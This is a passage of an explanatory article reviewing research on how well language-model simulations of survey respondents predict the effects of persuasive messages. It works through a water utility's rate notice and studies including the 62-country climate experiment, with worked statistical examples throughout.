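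Ashokkumar and colleagues also obtained high correlations with prominent open-weight models. Anyone can download and keep these models, which makes the finding easier to check. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a company can change or retire a model such as GPT-4 without notice, and other researchers may then be unable to repeat the work.

Bickley reports that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. This is compatible with the Pew Research Center's finding that simulated surveys did especially badly for Republicans, because Pew measured the level of opinion. A model can misjudge that level and still correctly predict how far a message moves people. All the participants were American, so these results don't cover populations like those in the 62-country climate experiment, which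 is relevant to the argument of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

### Pooling different experiments

A correlation across 70 experiments can be much higher than the correlation among the similar messages a user is choosing between. The table shows an invented archive of two experiments, one on water notices and one on videos about an unfamiliar technology.

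| Message | Measured effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice A | 1 | 3 |
| Notice B | 2 | 2 |
| Notice C | 3 | 1 |
| Video D | 9 | 11 |
| Video E | 10 | 10 |
| Video F | 11 | 9 |

The correlation is 0.92 across all six messages but −1 within each experiment, where the model ranks the three messages in reverse order. A utility that relied on the model's predictions would send notice A, the weakest of the three.

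The correlation is high because the videos have far larger effects than the notices, and the model predicts that difference correctly. To calculate it, take each message's distance from the average effect, which is 6 points for both columns, multiply the measured distance by the predicted one, and add up the products. The total has two parts:

96 (differences between the experiments) − 4 (differences within them) = 92

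Perfect predictions would give 100, so the correlation is 0.92. The part that matters for choosing a notice is negative but too small to affect the total much.

The 70 experiments in the *Nature* study came from several disciplines, so some of the overall correlation probably reflects differences between experiments. Predicting those differences could help the utility decide whether a mailing is worth doing, or whether a video would work better than a letter, but it doesn't help anyone choose between three drafts of the same letter.

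The wording of survey questions can raise a pooled correlation too. Suppose four messages raise support for the policies they argue for by 1, 3, 2 and 2 points, and a model predicts 4 points for each, so its predictions don't show which message works best. If the surveys for the last two messages had asked about opposition instead of support, the measured effects would be 1, 3, −2 and −2, the predictions would be 4, 4, −4 and −4, and the correlation would be 0.94. The model can reach that correlation just by predicting that an argument for a policy increases support and reduces opposition.

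The direction of a message's effect is often easy to guess. When Vivalt recoded the outcomes of economic trials so that a positive number always meant an improvement, relatively few of the measured effects were negative. A useful test for someone choosing a message should therefore compare messages with the same aim and outcome measure.

### Choosing among many messages

Megastudies come closer to that kind of test. A megastudy is a very large experiment that compares many interventions at once, usually on the same outcome. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 15 of them with 606 effects, about 40 each. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

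Part of the drop is to be expected even from a good forecaster. Interventions that share an aim tend to have similar effects, and when the true differences are small, sampling noise makes up more of the measured ones. Suppose the true effects of 40 messages have a standard deviation of 0.03 SD, while each measured effect has a standard error of 0.04 SD. If the errors are independent, the highest correlation that predictions can be expected to reach is

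√(0.03² / (0.03² + 0.04²)) = 0.6

Even a forecaster who knew every true effect exactly would get a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured effects. Experts forecasting the same megastudy face the same limit, so their accuracy is a fairer standard for GPT-4 than a correlation of 1. But matching the experts doesn't show that GPT-4 could pick the best message.

Even weak predictions can be worth having when they cost almost nothing. Imagine that the utility has 10 drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of the 10 will on average be 1.54 points better than a draft chosen at random. With predictions that correlate at 0.3 with the true effects, choosing the draft with the highest prediction gains about

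0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 points.

For a utility with 40,000 customers, that is about 184 more acceptances. It would probably gain more by using the model to drop the least promising drafts and then testing the rest on a sample of customers. (The same ability helps people who want to do harm, and Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify posts likely to reduce vaccination intentions.)

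A draft with a lower expected effect can be the better one to test if its range of possible results is wider. It may have a better chance of being exceptionally good, and a trial would show whether it is. Vivalt ranked forecasts by their 90th percentile, the value a result has a 10% chance of exceeding, instead of by their average. This replaced between 21% and 40% of the top tenth, depending on the model. A high 90th percentile can also come from expected noise in a small trial rather than from a promising draft.

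### Comparison with human forecasters

In the main archive, GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which is a demanding standard. Averaging 100 people's forecasts reduces the errors particular to each person to about a tenth of their size, though it leaves the errors they share. A utility manager who asks one colleague doesn't get that benefit, so a model that only matches a pooled forecast may still be better than the colleague's advice.

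GPT-4 also matched the experts in the test by Lippert and colleagues. That test used a single experiment, so differences between studies can't explain GPT-4's high correlation. However, a few unusual effects can strongly influence a correlation within one experiment.

Combining human and model forecasts worked best. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study the combination was more accurate than either source alone. The likely reason is that people and models make partly different mistakes. If two forecasts have the same expected squared error E, and their errors correlate at ρ, the expected squared error of their average is

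E × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two forecasts removes a quarter of the squared error if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and none if the correlation is 1. GPT and Claude seemed to make similar mistakes in Verasight's simulated poll, which may also explain why combining them helped so little. A few forecasts from the utility's customer service staff, who hear complaints every day, might therefore improve the average more than a second model would.

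Earlier trials of the same kind of intervention can also provide predictions. In a collection of development programmes that Vivalt published in 2020, the average of an intervention's other studies differed from the next study's result by a median of 0.093 SD. The median error of GPT-6 Astra's direct forecasts in 2026 was 0.053 SD. The two samples contain different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a recent model can be useful even where some human evidence already exists.

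### Effects about twice too large

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects than their order. Bickley reports that its predicted effects in the *Nature* study were around twice as large as the real ones. The overestimate doesn't matter if a user only wants to rank messages, but it can mislead anyone deciding whether a message is worth sending.

Suppose the explanatory paragraph makes the notice a page longer, and the utility recovers the extra printing and postage costs only if acceptance rises by at least 3 points. A simulation predicts a rise of 5 points, so the utility adds the paragraph. If the prediction is double the true effect, acceptance rises by only 2.5 points and the utility loses money.

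Inflated predictions also cause trouble for researchers, who might use a simulation in place of a small pilot study to decide how many participants they need. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, is

participants per group ≈ 16 / d²

If a model predicts an effect of 0.20 SD, researchers would plan a study with 400 people per group. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, they need 1,600 per group, and a study with only 400 has about a 29% chance of finding the effect. The researchers might then conclude that the message doesn't work, when their study was too small. This problem affects pilot testing, which scientists may well want these models for. Pilot testing is one of the uses that Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed, along with choosing interventions and identifying results that need replication.

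The inflation may arise partly because a simulated respondent's answer draws on the whole message, while many real customers skim a notice or are distracted. Models may also learn exaggerated effects from published research, because striking results are easier to publish than null ones.

Variance compression can add to the problem when researchers express effects in standard deviations. If real answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 2-point effect is 0.08 SD. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 10 points, the same effect is 0.20 SD. The simulated effect looks two and a half times as large as the real one, even though the shift in points is the same. Reporting effects in points as well would reveal this.

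Halving the predictions is a reasonable first correction for GPT-4 used as in the *Nature* study, but the right correction varies between studies. The Qwen-family simulation of news texts overstated the average effect more than sixfold, while the forecasts in Vivalt's tests needed little correction. Vivalt used newer models, asked them for the effects directly and studied economic interventions, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the improvement.

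### A model's predictions for its own headlines

If a model predicts that a message will work and the message has no effect, multiplying the prediction by a fixed factor can't correct the error. Feroz and Kunst encountered a problem like this in two preregistered experiments on news headlines, reported in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026). Language models rewrote liberal headlines in an attempt to make conservative readers find them more trustworthy. One approach softened the language by replacing emotive words. Another changed the ideological framing, the political point of view from which a headline presents its subject.

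Only changes to the framing made readers more receptive. Feroz and Kunst also found that the models systematically overestimated how well their own rewrites would work. They conclude that the models' psychological assumptions seem to differ from those that govern human responses.

Suppose a model predicts that softer wording will raise trust by 4 points and new framing will raise it by 6, but the real effects are 0 and 3. Halving the predictions gives 2 and 3, which is correct for framing, but a newspaper would still wrongly expect softer wording to help. Editors would accept softer wording more easily than new framing because it doesn't change the headline's political viewpoint, so the error could well affect what the newspaper does.

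Models may favour their own writing, but a general tendency to overestimate effects could be enough to explain the result, since GPT-4 also overestimated the effects of material in the *Nature* archive that it hadn't written. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask a model to predict the effects of its own rewrites and of rewrites by human editors, without telling it which is which, and compare both sets of predictions with readers' reactions.

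A utility faces the same risk if it has a model draft a gentler version of its notice and then asks the model whether customers will respond better to it. A favourable answer is only weak evidence that they will. The utility would do better to show both versions to a few hundred randomly chosen customers, although a sample of that size would detect only a large difference.

### Field experiments and economic trials

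The evidence is less detailed for field experiments, which measure how people behave in ordinary life, than for survey experiments, which measure what people say soon after reading a message. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes an automated system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics research with 78% accuracy.

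That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, and well-known experiments are the most likely to be in a model's training data. An accuracy score also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects were the right size.

Accuracy was also uneven. The distributions of Chen and colleagues' results were either highly skewed or had two peaks, so the average of 78% doesn't describe a typical experiment well. They found that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas could be especially difficult to predict. On these subjects, people may not behave the way they say people should, and written text may contain more about how people should behave than about how they do. A utility's notice telling customers that their neighbours use less water than they do appeals to a social norm, so 78% may be too optimistic for it.

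Vivalt's direct forecasts are better evidence about current models because they cover results released after each model's training cutoff. On the 862 questions released from May 2026 on, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared error of 0.030, GPT-6 Astra had 0.021, and the other four models had between 0.022 and 0.024. Most of the improvement over GPT-5.1 therefore came with the next models.

Astra's squared error is roughly 50% lower than that of always predicting zero when every paper has the same weight, but only 36% lower when every question does. A few papers with large errors account for much of the total, so a user can't assume that the error for a new trial will be close to the average.

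The way the trials were selected limits how far these results apply to persuasion. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions from 39 papers, but most had no matching result in the papers, and only 1,459 remained after all the checks. The studies also had unusually clear plans, and some of the interventions, such as bans on phones in schools, have little in common with a message. Forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions, but those studies may be easier to predict for other reasons. The utility should probably still give the model the full notice, the recipients' circumstances and the exact question it will ask them, since doing so takes little effort.

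Astra's median error of 0.053 SD is still large for single messages. If one draft has a true effect of 0.08 SD and another 0.11 SD, errors of that size can easily reverse their order. The forecasts could still rank the drafts correctly if the model made the same error on both, but we can't tell whether that happens from an average error over many different trials. Random variation between runs is a smaller problem for recent models. When Vivalt repeated the same requests, Astra's forecasts changed by 0.011 SD on average and GPT-5.1's by 0.040 SD.

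### Messages that work better for some people

When a message affects one group more than another, the average effect is a poor guide to either. Researchers call the difference between the two effects an interaction. If the utility's notice raises acceptance by 4 points among homeowners and 1 point among renters, and the groups are the same size, the average effect is 2.5 points and the interaction is 3 points.

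Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects, the effects averaged over everybody, but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the sizes of effects.

Some of this difference follows from the arithmetic. A main effect is the difference between two averages, while an interaction is the difference between two such differences:

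interaction = (homeowners with notice − homeowners without) − (renters with notice − renters without)

An interaction, the difference between a message's effects on two groups, is calculated from four simulated averages, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and equally large, the typical error in the interaction is √2, or about 1.4, times the error in the effect for either group. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects being compared, so the same error is larger relative to the interaction. A utility that wants to write one notice for homeowners and another for renters would be relying on this kind of prediction, which GPT-4 got right less than half the time.

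## Why realistic answers can give the wrong effect

Before relying on simulated customers, the water utility would probably compare their answers with an old customer survey. It is much less likely to have run a randomized experiment on one of its notices. Researchers, too, have mostly tested simulations by how closely the answers resemble real ones. Li and Ji, in a paper also circulated as *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, examined whether realistic answers are a sign of accurate effects by measuring both on the same simulated answers.

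### An experiment in 62 countries

The human data come from a climate change experiment that Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) report in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned people to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text. One intervention told participants that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity. Another described growing public concern, and a third had participants write a letter for a child to read in 25 years. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration* (2024), which describes the dataset, reports 59,508 eligible participants in 63 countries. Li and Ji merged Taiwan with China, leaving 62 countries.

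Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies on scales from 0 to 100. They could then complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for planting a real tree. Li and Ji converted the number of trees to the same 0 to 100 scale.

The real effects were small. The largest increases from any intervention were 2.3 points in belief and 2.6 points in policy support. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

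Li and Ji gave three small models a profile of each participant, including age, gender, country, education, household appliances and political views. If the participant had received an intervention, the prompt also included its text. The models then answered the questions about belief, policy and tree planting in separate runs.

### Similar errors in answers, twice the error in effects

For comparison, Li and Ji predicted the same answers with ordinary linear regression, which adds up weighted facts from the profile, and with LASSO, a version that shrinks the weights and drops the least useful facts. The table gives the mean absolute errors in points.

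| | Regression | LASSO | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Effects, average | 4.4 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Effects on belief | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Effects on policy support | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Effects on tree planting | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 8.4 |

The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as the regressions did, even though Li and Ji had fitted the regressions to human answers from this experiment and gave the models no examples. But the models' errors in predicting effects were about twice as large as the regressions' errors.

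Suppose a model's predictions of residents' ratings of the water charge are each off by 16 points, half too high and half too low, so that its averages are exactly right. If we then add 8 points to its prediction for everyone who has read the notice, half of the errors for those people grow to 24 points and the other half shrink to 8. The average error is still 16 points, but the predicted effect of the notice is 8 points too large. GPT-4o-mini's errors for climate belief were close to these numbers, at 16.0 points for individual answers and 7.8 for effects.

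The regressions' advantage on effects is harder to interpret because Li and Ji describe the fitting in two ways. In one description, they fitted a single regression to all 12 groups. That regression would not have included which message each person had read, so its predicted effects would have been close to zero. The models would then have been about twice as far from the measured effects as a forecast of no effect. In the other description, they fitted a separate regression for each group. This would have given the regressions an unfair advantage, because they would have used the answers of other people who had read the same message.

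Sampling noise also accounts for some of the error. The sample averages about 80 people per group in each country, across 12 groups and 62 countries. If their belief ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect forecast of a country's true effect would miss the measured effect by about 2.5 points on average. That could explain most of the regressions' error of 3.0 points on belief, but not the models' errors of 6.5 to 12.5.

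The errors also depended on the kind of message. GPT-4o-mini overstated the effect on belief by an average of 3.3 points for messages about social norms and national values. For interventions that relied on imagination or emotion, such as writing the letter, it overstated the effect by 10.1 points, more than four times the largest real effect. Li and Ji suggest that an argument persuades through its text, while an imagination exercise works through an experience that differs from person to person and shows up less in writing. If so, the utility should be especially wary of predictions for a notice that asks customers to picture a summer without water.

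### Choosing a prompt by its realism

A utility might try several prompts and keep the one whose answers best match its old survey. Li and Ji also tested this approach. They tried five additions to the basic prompt on the control group and chose two for further testing. One, few-shot prompting, showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. The other, a "values-first" prompt, had the model infer a person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering.

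Of the five, few-shot prompting gave the most realistic individual answers. How it changed the predicted effects depended heavily on the model, and it made some far less accurate. Claude 3 Haiku's error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rose from 16.4 to 36.7. The examples included answers from people who had received the intervention, but six people are far too few to reveal an effect of a point or two, so the examples may have added more noise than information.

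Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two other climate experiments. One tested six ways of preparing people to resist climate disinformation in 12 countries, and the other tested two messages about scientific consensus in 27 countries.

| Experiment | Prompt | Error in answers | Error in effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 countries | Basic | 28.07 | 26.52 |
| 12 countries | Few-shot | 21.09 | 19.28 |
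| 12 countries | Values-first | 29.70 | 4.31 |
| 27 countries | Basic | 10.74 | 3.20 |
| 27 countries | Few-shot | 10.73 | 3.22 |
| 27 countries | Values-first | 11.51 | 2.91 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the least realistic answers gave the most accurate effects. In the 12-country experiment, few-shot prompting gave the most realistic answers but had more than four times the error in effects. The prompts differed so little in the 27-country experiment that its result only weakly supports the general point. The models also did about as well as the regressions there, but did worse than them on both answers and effects in the 12-country experiment. The 27-country experiment may have been easier because it measured only opinions.

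Testing how realistic a model's answers are is a poor way to choose a prompt, because the prompt has little influence on answer error but much more on errors in predicted effects. In Li and Ji's analysis of the 62-country data, the prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in answer error. Nearly all of that variation depended on whether the question was about belief, policy or tree planting. The prompt, together with how its influence differed across these three outcomes, explained between 24% and 65% of the variation in effect error.

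Realistic answers were also a poor guide to which countries' effects a simulation would predict accurately. For GPT-4o-mini, the rank correlation between a country's error in answers and its error in effects was 0.22 for belief, 0.12 for policy support and −0.08 for tree planting, where 1 would mean that both errors put the countries in the same order. The 10 countries with the most accurate answers and the 10 with the most accurate effects shared only two, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Two lists of 10 drawn at random from 62 countries would share 1.6 on average. The groups of people with the largest errors also differed depending on whether Li and Ji measured errors in answers or in effects.

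### Belief and action

Li and Ji's main explanation for the errors in predicted behaviour is that the models tie what people do too closely to what they believe. Among the real participants, the correlation between tree planting and belief in climate change was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with few-shot prompting and 0.75 with the values-first prompt. Squaring the correlations shows that belief accounted for about 1% of the variation in real tree planting and 56% in the values-first simulation.

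The same thing happened to effects. In the human data, an intervention's effect on belief was almost unrelated to its effect on tree planting, with a correlation of −0.03. With the values-first prompt, the correlation was 0.82. That prompt draws on a psychological theory in which values lead to beliefs, beliefs to a sense of obligation, and obligation to action, so it may have strengthened a link that was already too strong. The prompt reduced the overall error in effects by 34% to 41% across the three models, but did little to reduce the error for tree planting.

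Time may be another reason why the interventions in the human experiment affected belief and action differently. The intervention that most increased belief and the one that most increased policy support both reduced tree planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues point out that the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have had less time or patience left for the task. After an adjustment for the time each intervention took, five of the 11 increased planting. A simulated respondent doesn't run out of time, so some of the models' error may come from leaving out this limit rather than from misrepresenting how beliefs affect behaviour.

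Studies of other subjects have also found overly tight links. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models detailed profiles of participants in three surveys about false claims, two in the United States and one in South Korea. The rank correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it ranged from 0.34 to 0.61 among the real participants and from 0.74 to 0.96 in the simulations. People can share claims they don't believe, for amusement or to signal their loyalties. The profiles explained at most 23% of the variation in the human answers, but 58% to 87% in the simulated ones.

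Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before making these comparisons. Averaging removes random variation and tends to strengthen correlations, so a single model's correlations might be weaker. They also did an exploratory search for an origin in training text. In an openly available training collection, they found that passages on misinformation often mention trust in science and social media use, the kinds of traits the simulations gave too much weight to. Li and Ji offer a similar explanation, that people usually write about behaviour as following from reasons and less often about believing one thing and doing another.

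To see what drove the predictions, Li and Ji edited three of the climate messages and ran GPT-4o-mini again. In one edit, they removed the consensus message's persuasive force by saying that the causes of warming were still under study instead of attributing it to human activity. In another, they reversed the message's force by blaming natural cycles. Weakening the messages reduced the model's overestimates for belief and policy support (by 4.5 and 3.7 points, respectively, for the consensus message), which suggests that the predicted attitudes responded to the argument. The predicted actions showed no coherent response to the edits.

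Li and Ji also tried correcting the link by telling the model to treat views and behaviour as separate, but this didn't consistently help. When they added that behaviour often changes less than opinion because of habit, cost and social context, the error in the predicted effect on action fell from 1.36 to 1.20 points for the consensus message and barely changed for the social norms message. The error rose from 0.24 to 0.88 for the exercise in which people wrote to themselves from the future, because the model now predicted too small an effect. A general warning about behaviour doesn't contain the information needed to correct a particular prediction.

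### When the message changes the simulated person

The models also misjudged effects on belief, which too tight a link between belief and action can't explain. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that could affect any outcome. A persona prompt leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from the whole prompt, including the message. The simulated people who receive the message may then differ from those who don't, even though their written descriptions are identical.

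Suppose environmentally minded customers rate the water charge at 70 and other customers rate it at 40, and the notice changes nobody's opinion. Without the notice, the model's answers correspond to a population in which half the customers are environmentally minded, so the average is 55. The notice mentions river conservation, which leads the model to answer as if 60% were. The average becomes

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58

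and the simulation shows a 3-point effect that doesn't exist. Random assignment prevents this in a real experiment because people's earlier lives don't depend on which letter they receive. In a simulation, the same shift can also hide a real effect if it goes in the other direction.

Lin and colleagues detect the problem by asking simulated people about things the message can't have changed, such as their race. The utility could ask whether the respondent's home lost water when a main burst last winter. If the share answering yes differs between the two groups by more than chance, the groups differ in more than the message. Adding the missing fact to every persona can reduce the bias. Lin and colleagues found that this worked best for facts closely related to both the message and the outcome, while less relevant facts helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse. Their study covered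 a range of models but did not reanalyse Li and Ji's simulations, so it is unknown how much of the error in those simulations comes from this problem.

### Checking effects directly

The diagnostic framework that Li and Ji draw from their results starts by independently checking the predicted effects against a real experiment. They recommend separate checks for attitudes and behaviour, and for different kinds of intervention, because a model that predicts one well may not predict another well. For the utility, this would mean sending two versions of an earlier notice to randomly chosen customers and comparing the difference in their responses with the simulated difference. An old survey can't replace that experiment, even if it has many questions.

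Some of Li and Ji's other tests cost less and can expose a bad simulation early. The utility could check whether support for the charge is as strongly correlated with payment among simulated customers as among real ones. It could also remove the explanation from its notice, or replace it with a bad one, and see whether the predictions change accordingly. Passing these tests wouldn't show that the predicted effects are the right size. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) likewise argues that matching averages isn't enough for studying differences within a group, and that simulated people should also reproduce the variation in real answers and the relationships between those answers.

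### Newer models

Li and Ji tested three small, inexpensive models without fine-tuning them, and much stronger models now exist. All the experiments in the study concern climate change, where the link between attitudes and behaviour may be weaker than elsewhere. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full comparison with larger or more recent models.

In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested nine models against 20 sources of human data, with separate tests for the distribution of answers, the relationships between answers and the effects of experiments. They concluded that strong performance in one area does not establish accuracy in the others, which supports the distinction between realistic answers and accurate effects. Richer profiles improved some models' predictions and worsened others'. Most of the researchers work for Artificial Societies,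 the company the benchmark is named after.

In the closest test of a recent model, Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments on climate norms. In one, participants learned that 79% of Americans believe the country's people ought to make an effort to combat climate change. The more real participants had underestimated that figure, the more they raised their estimates. Sonnet reproduced this pattern well, with a slope of −0.162 against −0.182 among people, but the average change in belief it simulated was far too small.

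Unlike the older models, Sonnet did not exaggerate what follows from a change in belief. The message had almost no effect on people's intentions to speak out about climate change, and Sonnet predicted an effect of 0.028 SD. But the experiment measured stated intentions, not actions. Sonnet's simulated beliefs also hardly changed, so the experiment can't show whether it would have exaggerated the effect of a realistic change in belief on behaviour.

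## Predicting whether a particular person will change their mind

The water utility also wants to know whether its notice will win over one customer who has complained twice this year. An accurate prediction of the notice's average effect doesn't help much with this. Suppose 50 customers accept the new charge and 50 oppose it. After reading the notice, 12 opponents accept the charge and 8 supporters turn against it, so acceptance rises by 4 points. A model that predicts 12 gains and 8 losses gets the average effect right. But if it picked its 12 opponents at random, only about three of them would be people who changed their minds.

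Randomized experiments can't show which people changed their minds because of a message. Each participant either reads the message or doesn't, so researchers can't observe how that person would have answered otherwise. To study individuals, they usually ask each person the same question before and after the message. This records every change of answer, including those that would have happened without the message.

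### Matching each participant with a simulation

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 391 people in the UK with simulated versions of them. For each of three topics (universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic), participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. After reading, they rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

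Six models received each participant's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, along with the same three comments. They predicted the second rating and the ranking.

| Model | Average bias (human rating minus prediction) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
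| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

After Pohl and colleagues corrected for testing six models, only Llama's bias was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's bias would have been significant if it had been the only model tested. Some biases also cancelled out across topics and sets of comments, so a model with no overall bias could still be biased on a single topic.

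GPT-5 mini had the smallest bias and the second-largest error. Its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so its average prediction was nearly correct even though it was off by 0.82 points for a typical person. A utility that checked only the average would have chosen one of the worst models for predicting individuals.

Even the smaller errors are hard to judge unless they are compared with a forecast that nobody changes their mind, because a model given someone's first rating can do fairly well just by repeating it.

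The models also got the pattern of change wrong. People were much more likely to keep their first rating than the models predicted, but those who did change it tended to move further. Suppose that out of 10 customers, eight don't move and two move by 3 points. A simulation where six customers move by 1 point has the same average movement, 0.6 points, but it would lead the utility to expect many customers to soften slightly, when in fact a few will come round completely and the rest won't change their minds. The models mostly predicted too many neutral final ratings and too few extreme ones. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model may tend to change the rating because the prompt mentions that it could change, but they didn't test this.

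The wording of the statement affected some models more than it affected people. Half the participants saw "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" and half saw the opposite claim. After reading the comments, real participants' support for a basic income fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.43 and 0.36 points). In Gemini's simulation, it fell by 0.54 points in the first group and by only 0.05 in the second.

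### The starting view

All six models failed when they didn't know the person's first rating. Pohl and colleagues had them guess it from the person's demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, then predict the second rating from that guess. The guesses included too few strong opinions, and every model's predictions of the second rating were now biased.

Demographics and personality contributed little even when the models had the person's first rating. When Pohl and colleagues removed one or both from the prompts of three models, the bias grew in some cases and shrank in others. This may be because, apart from one difference between part-time and full-time workers, none of these traits was noticeably associated with how the human participants changed their ratings. But the researchers had deliberately avoided topics closely tied to people's identity, so including someone's party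 in the prompt might be more useful for an argument about immigration.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 open-weight models to simulate 341 people from their demographics and personality scores. The participants had rated how far they believed statements on a political topic, either immigration or oil and fuel, then seen other people's ratings and reasons and had a chance to revise their own. The best correlation between simulated and real starting beliefs was 0.31. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to reject the statements more than people did. Two-thirds of the statements were false, so these models may have been judging whether a statement was true instead of whether the person believed it.

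The predicted changes of belief correlated only weakly with the real ones, probably in part because each model had to start from its own guess at the person's initial belief. Suppose a person rates a statement 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the simulated version rates it 2, and both then learn that other people's average is 3. If both move towards the average, the person's rating goes down and the simulated one goes up. The model has reproduced the way the person responds to others but still predicts a change in the wrong direction.

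The models conformed too much to reproduce even that response very well. Among the participants, the gap between others' average rating and their own had a correlation of about 0.32 with how they then changed their rating. The correlation was higher in 11 of the 12 models, significantly so in eight, and reached 0.55 in one. If a utility tells its simulated customers that most of their neighbours accept the charge, too many of them will probably accept it too. Proma and colleagues tested only open-weight models with short descriptions of each person, so stronger models with fuller descriptions might do better.

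A wrong starting view causes more trouble in a simulation with several rounds, such as an online debate in which simulated people read one another's posts. Even if the first round starts from real people's opinions, each later round starts from the views the model predicted in the previous one, so errors can build up. Pohl and colleagues call this risk simulation drift, although they tested only a single round.

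*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener with a separate record of its beliefs, so the model doesn't have to infer them from the conversation. The listener is built around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with probabilities that change as new evidence arrives, and every message updates it. The researchers scored how closely the changes in the listener's beliefs resembled those of real people talking with a language model. The listener scored 81, ordinary prompted models scored 64, and a human reference scored 80. The score measures whether beliefs move in a humanlike way, so a listener can score well without matching what any particular person will believe at the end.

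The customer's two complaints may be the best evidence of her starting view if they were about prices. If they were about a leak, the utility would have to ask her what her view is.

### Which arguments succeed

Knowing the starting view doesn't tell a model which argument will change it. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, the models' rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to those of the people they simulated. Three comments form three pairs, and the researchers scored each ranking as

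(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 3

so identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. The average was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model. Participants disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, so no single ranking could have suited them all. The models, however, gave much the same ranking whoever they were simulating.

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people who post an opinion award a "delta" to replies that change their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one to the same post that hadn't. Eight models read the post and one reply at a time, and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's view. They had no description of the poster, but the post gave the poster's opinion and the reasons for it, often a much fuller account of the starting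 view than a number on a scale.

Agreement with the real outcomes was still slight. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.079 for GPT-4o mini and 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% for any model and the formula simplifies to

kappa = 2 × accuracy − 1.

GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The posts come from a public 2016 dataset, so the models may have seen them in training, which could have raised even these scores.

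Chen and colleagues then compared the features of replies that persuaded people with those of replies that the models predicted would. Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade people, and the models also predicted more success for them. But people were more likely to award a delta to a reply that brought in words and ideas absent from their post, while the models predicted more success for replies that stayed close to it. Confident language made replies more likely to persuade people but had no measurable effect on the models' predictions.

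The models also undervalued appeals to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded people 42% of the time, but the models predicted 24% on average. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only about 60 such replies. The models tended to overvalue signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, when a reply combined them with other appeals. Replies that used logic, emotion and credibility together persuaded people 57% of the time, but the models predicted 66%. If the same holds for water bills, a model might recommend quoting the chief engineer to a customer who would respond better to a story about a family whose supply failed.

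Consulting several models would not help much, because their agreement mostly reflects what they have in common. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, and even the lowest of these values was higher than the kappa between any model and the posters.

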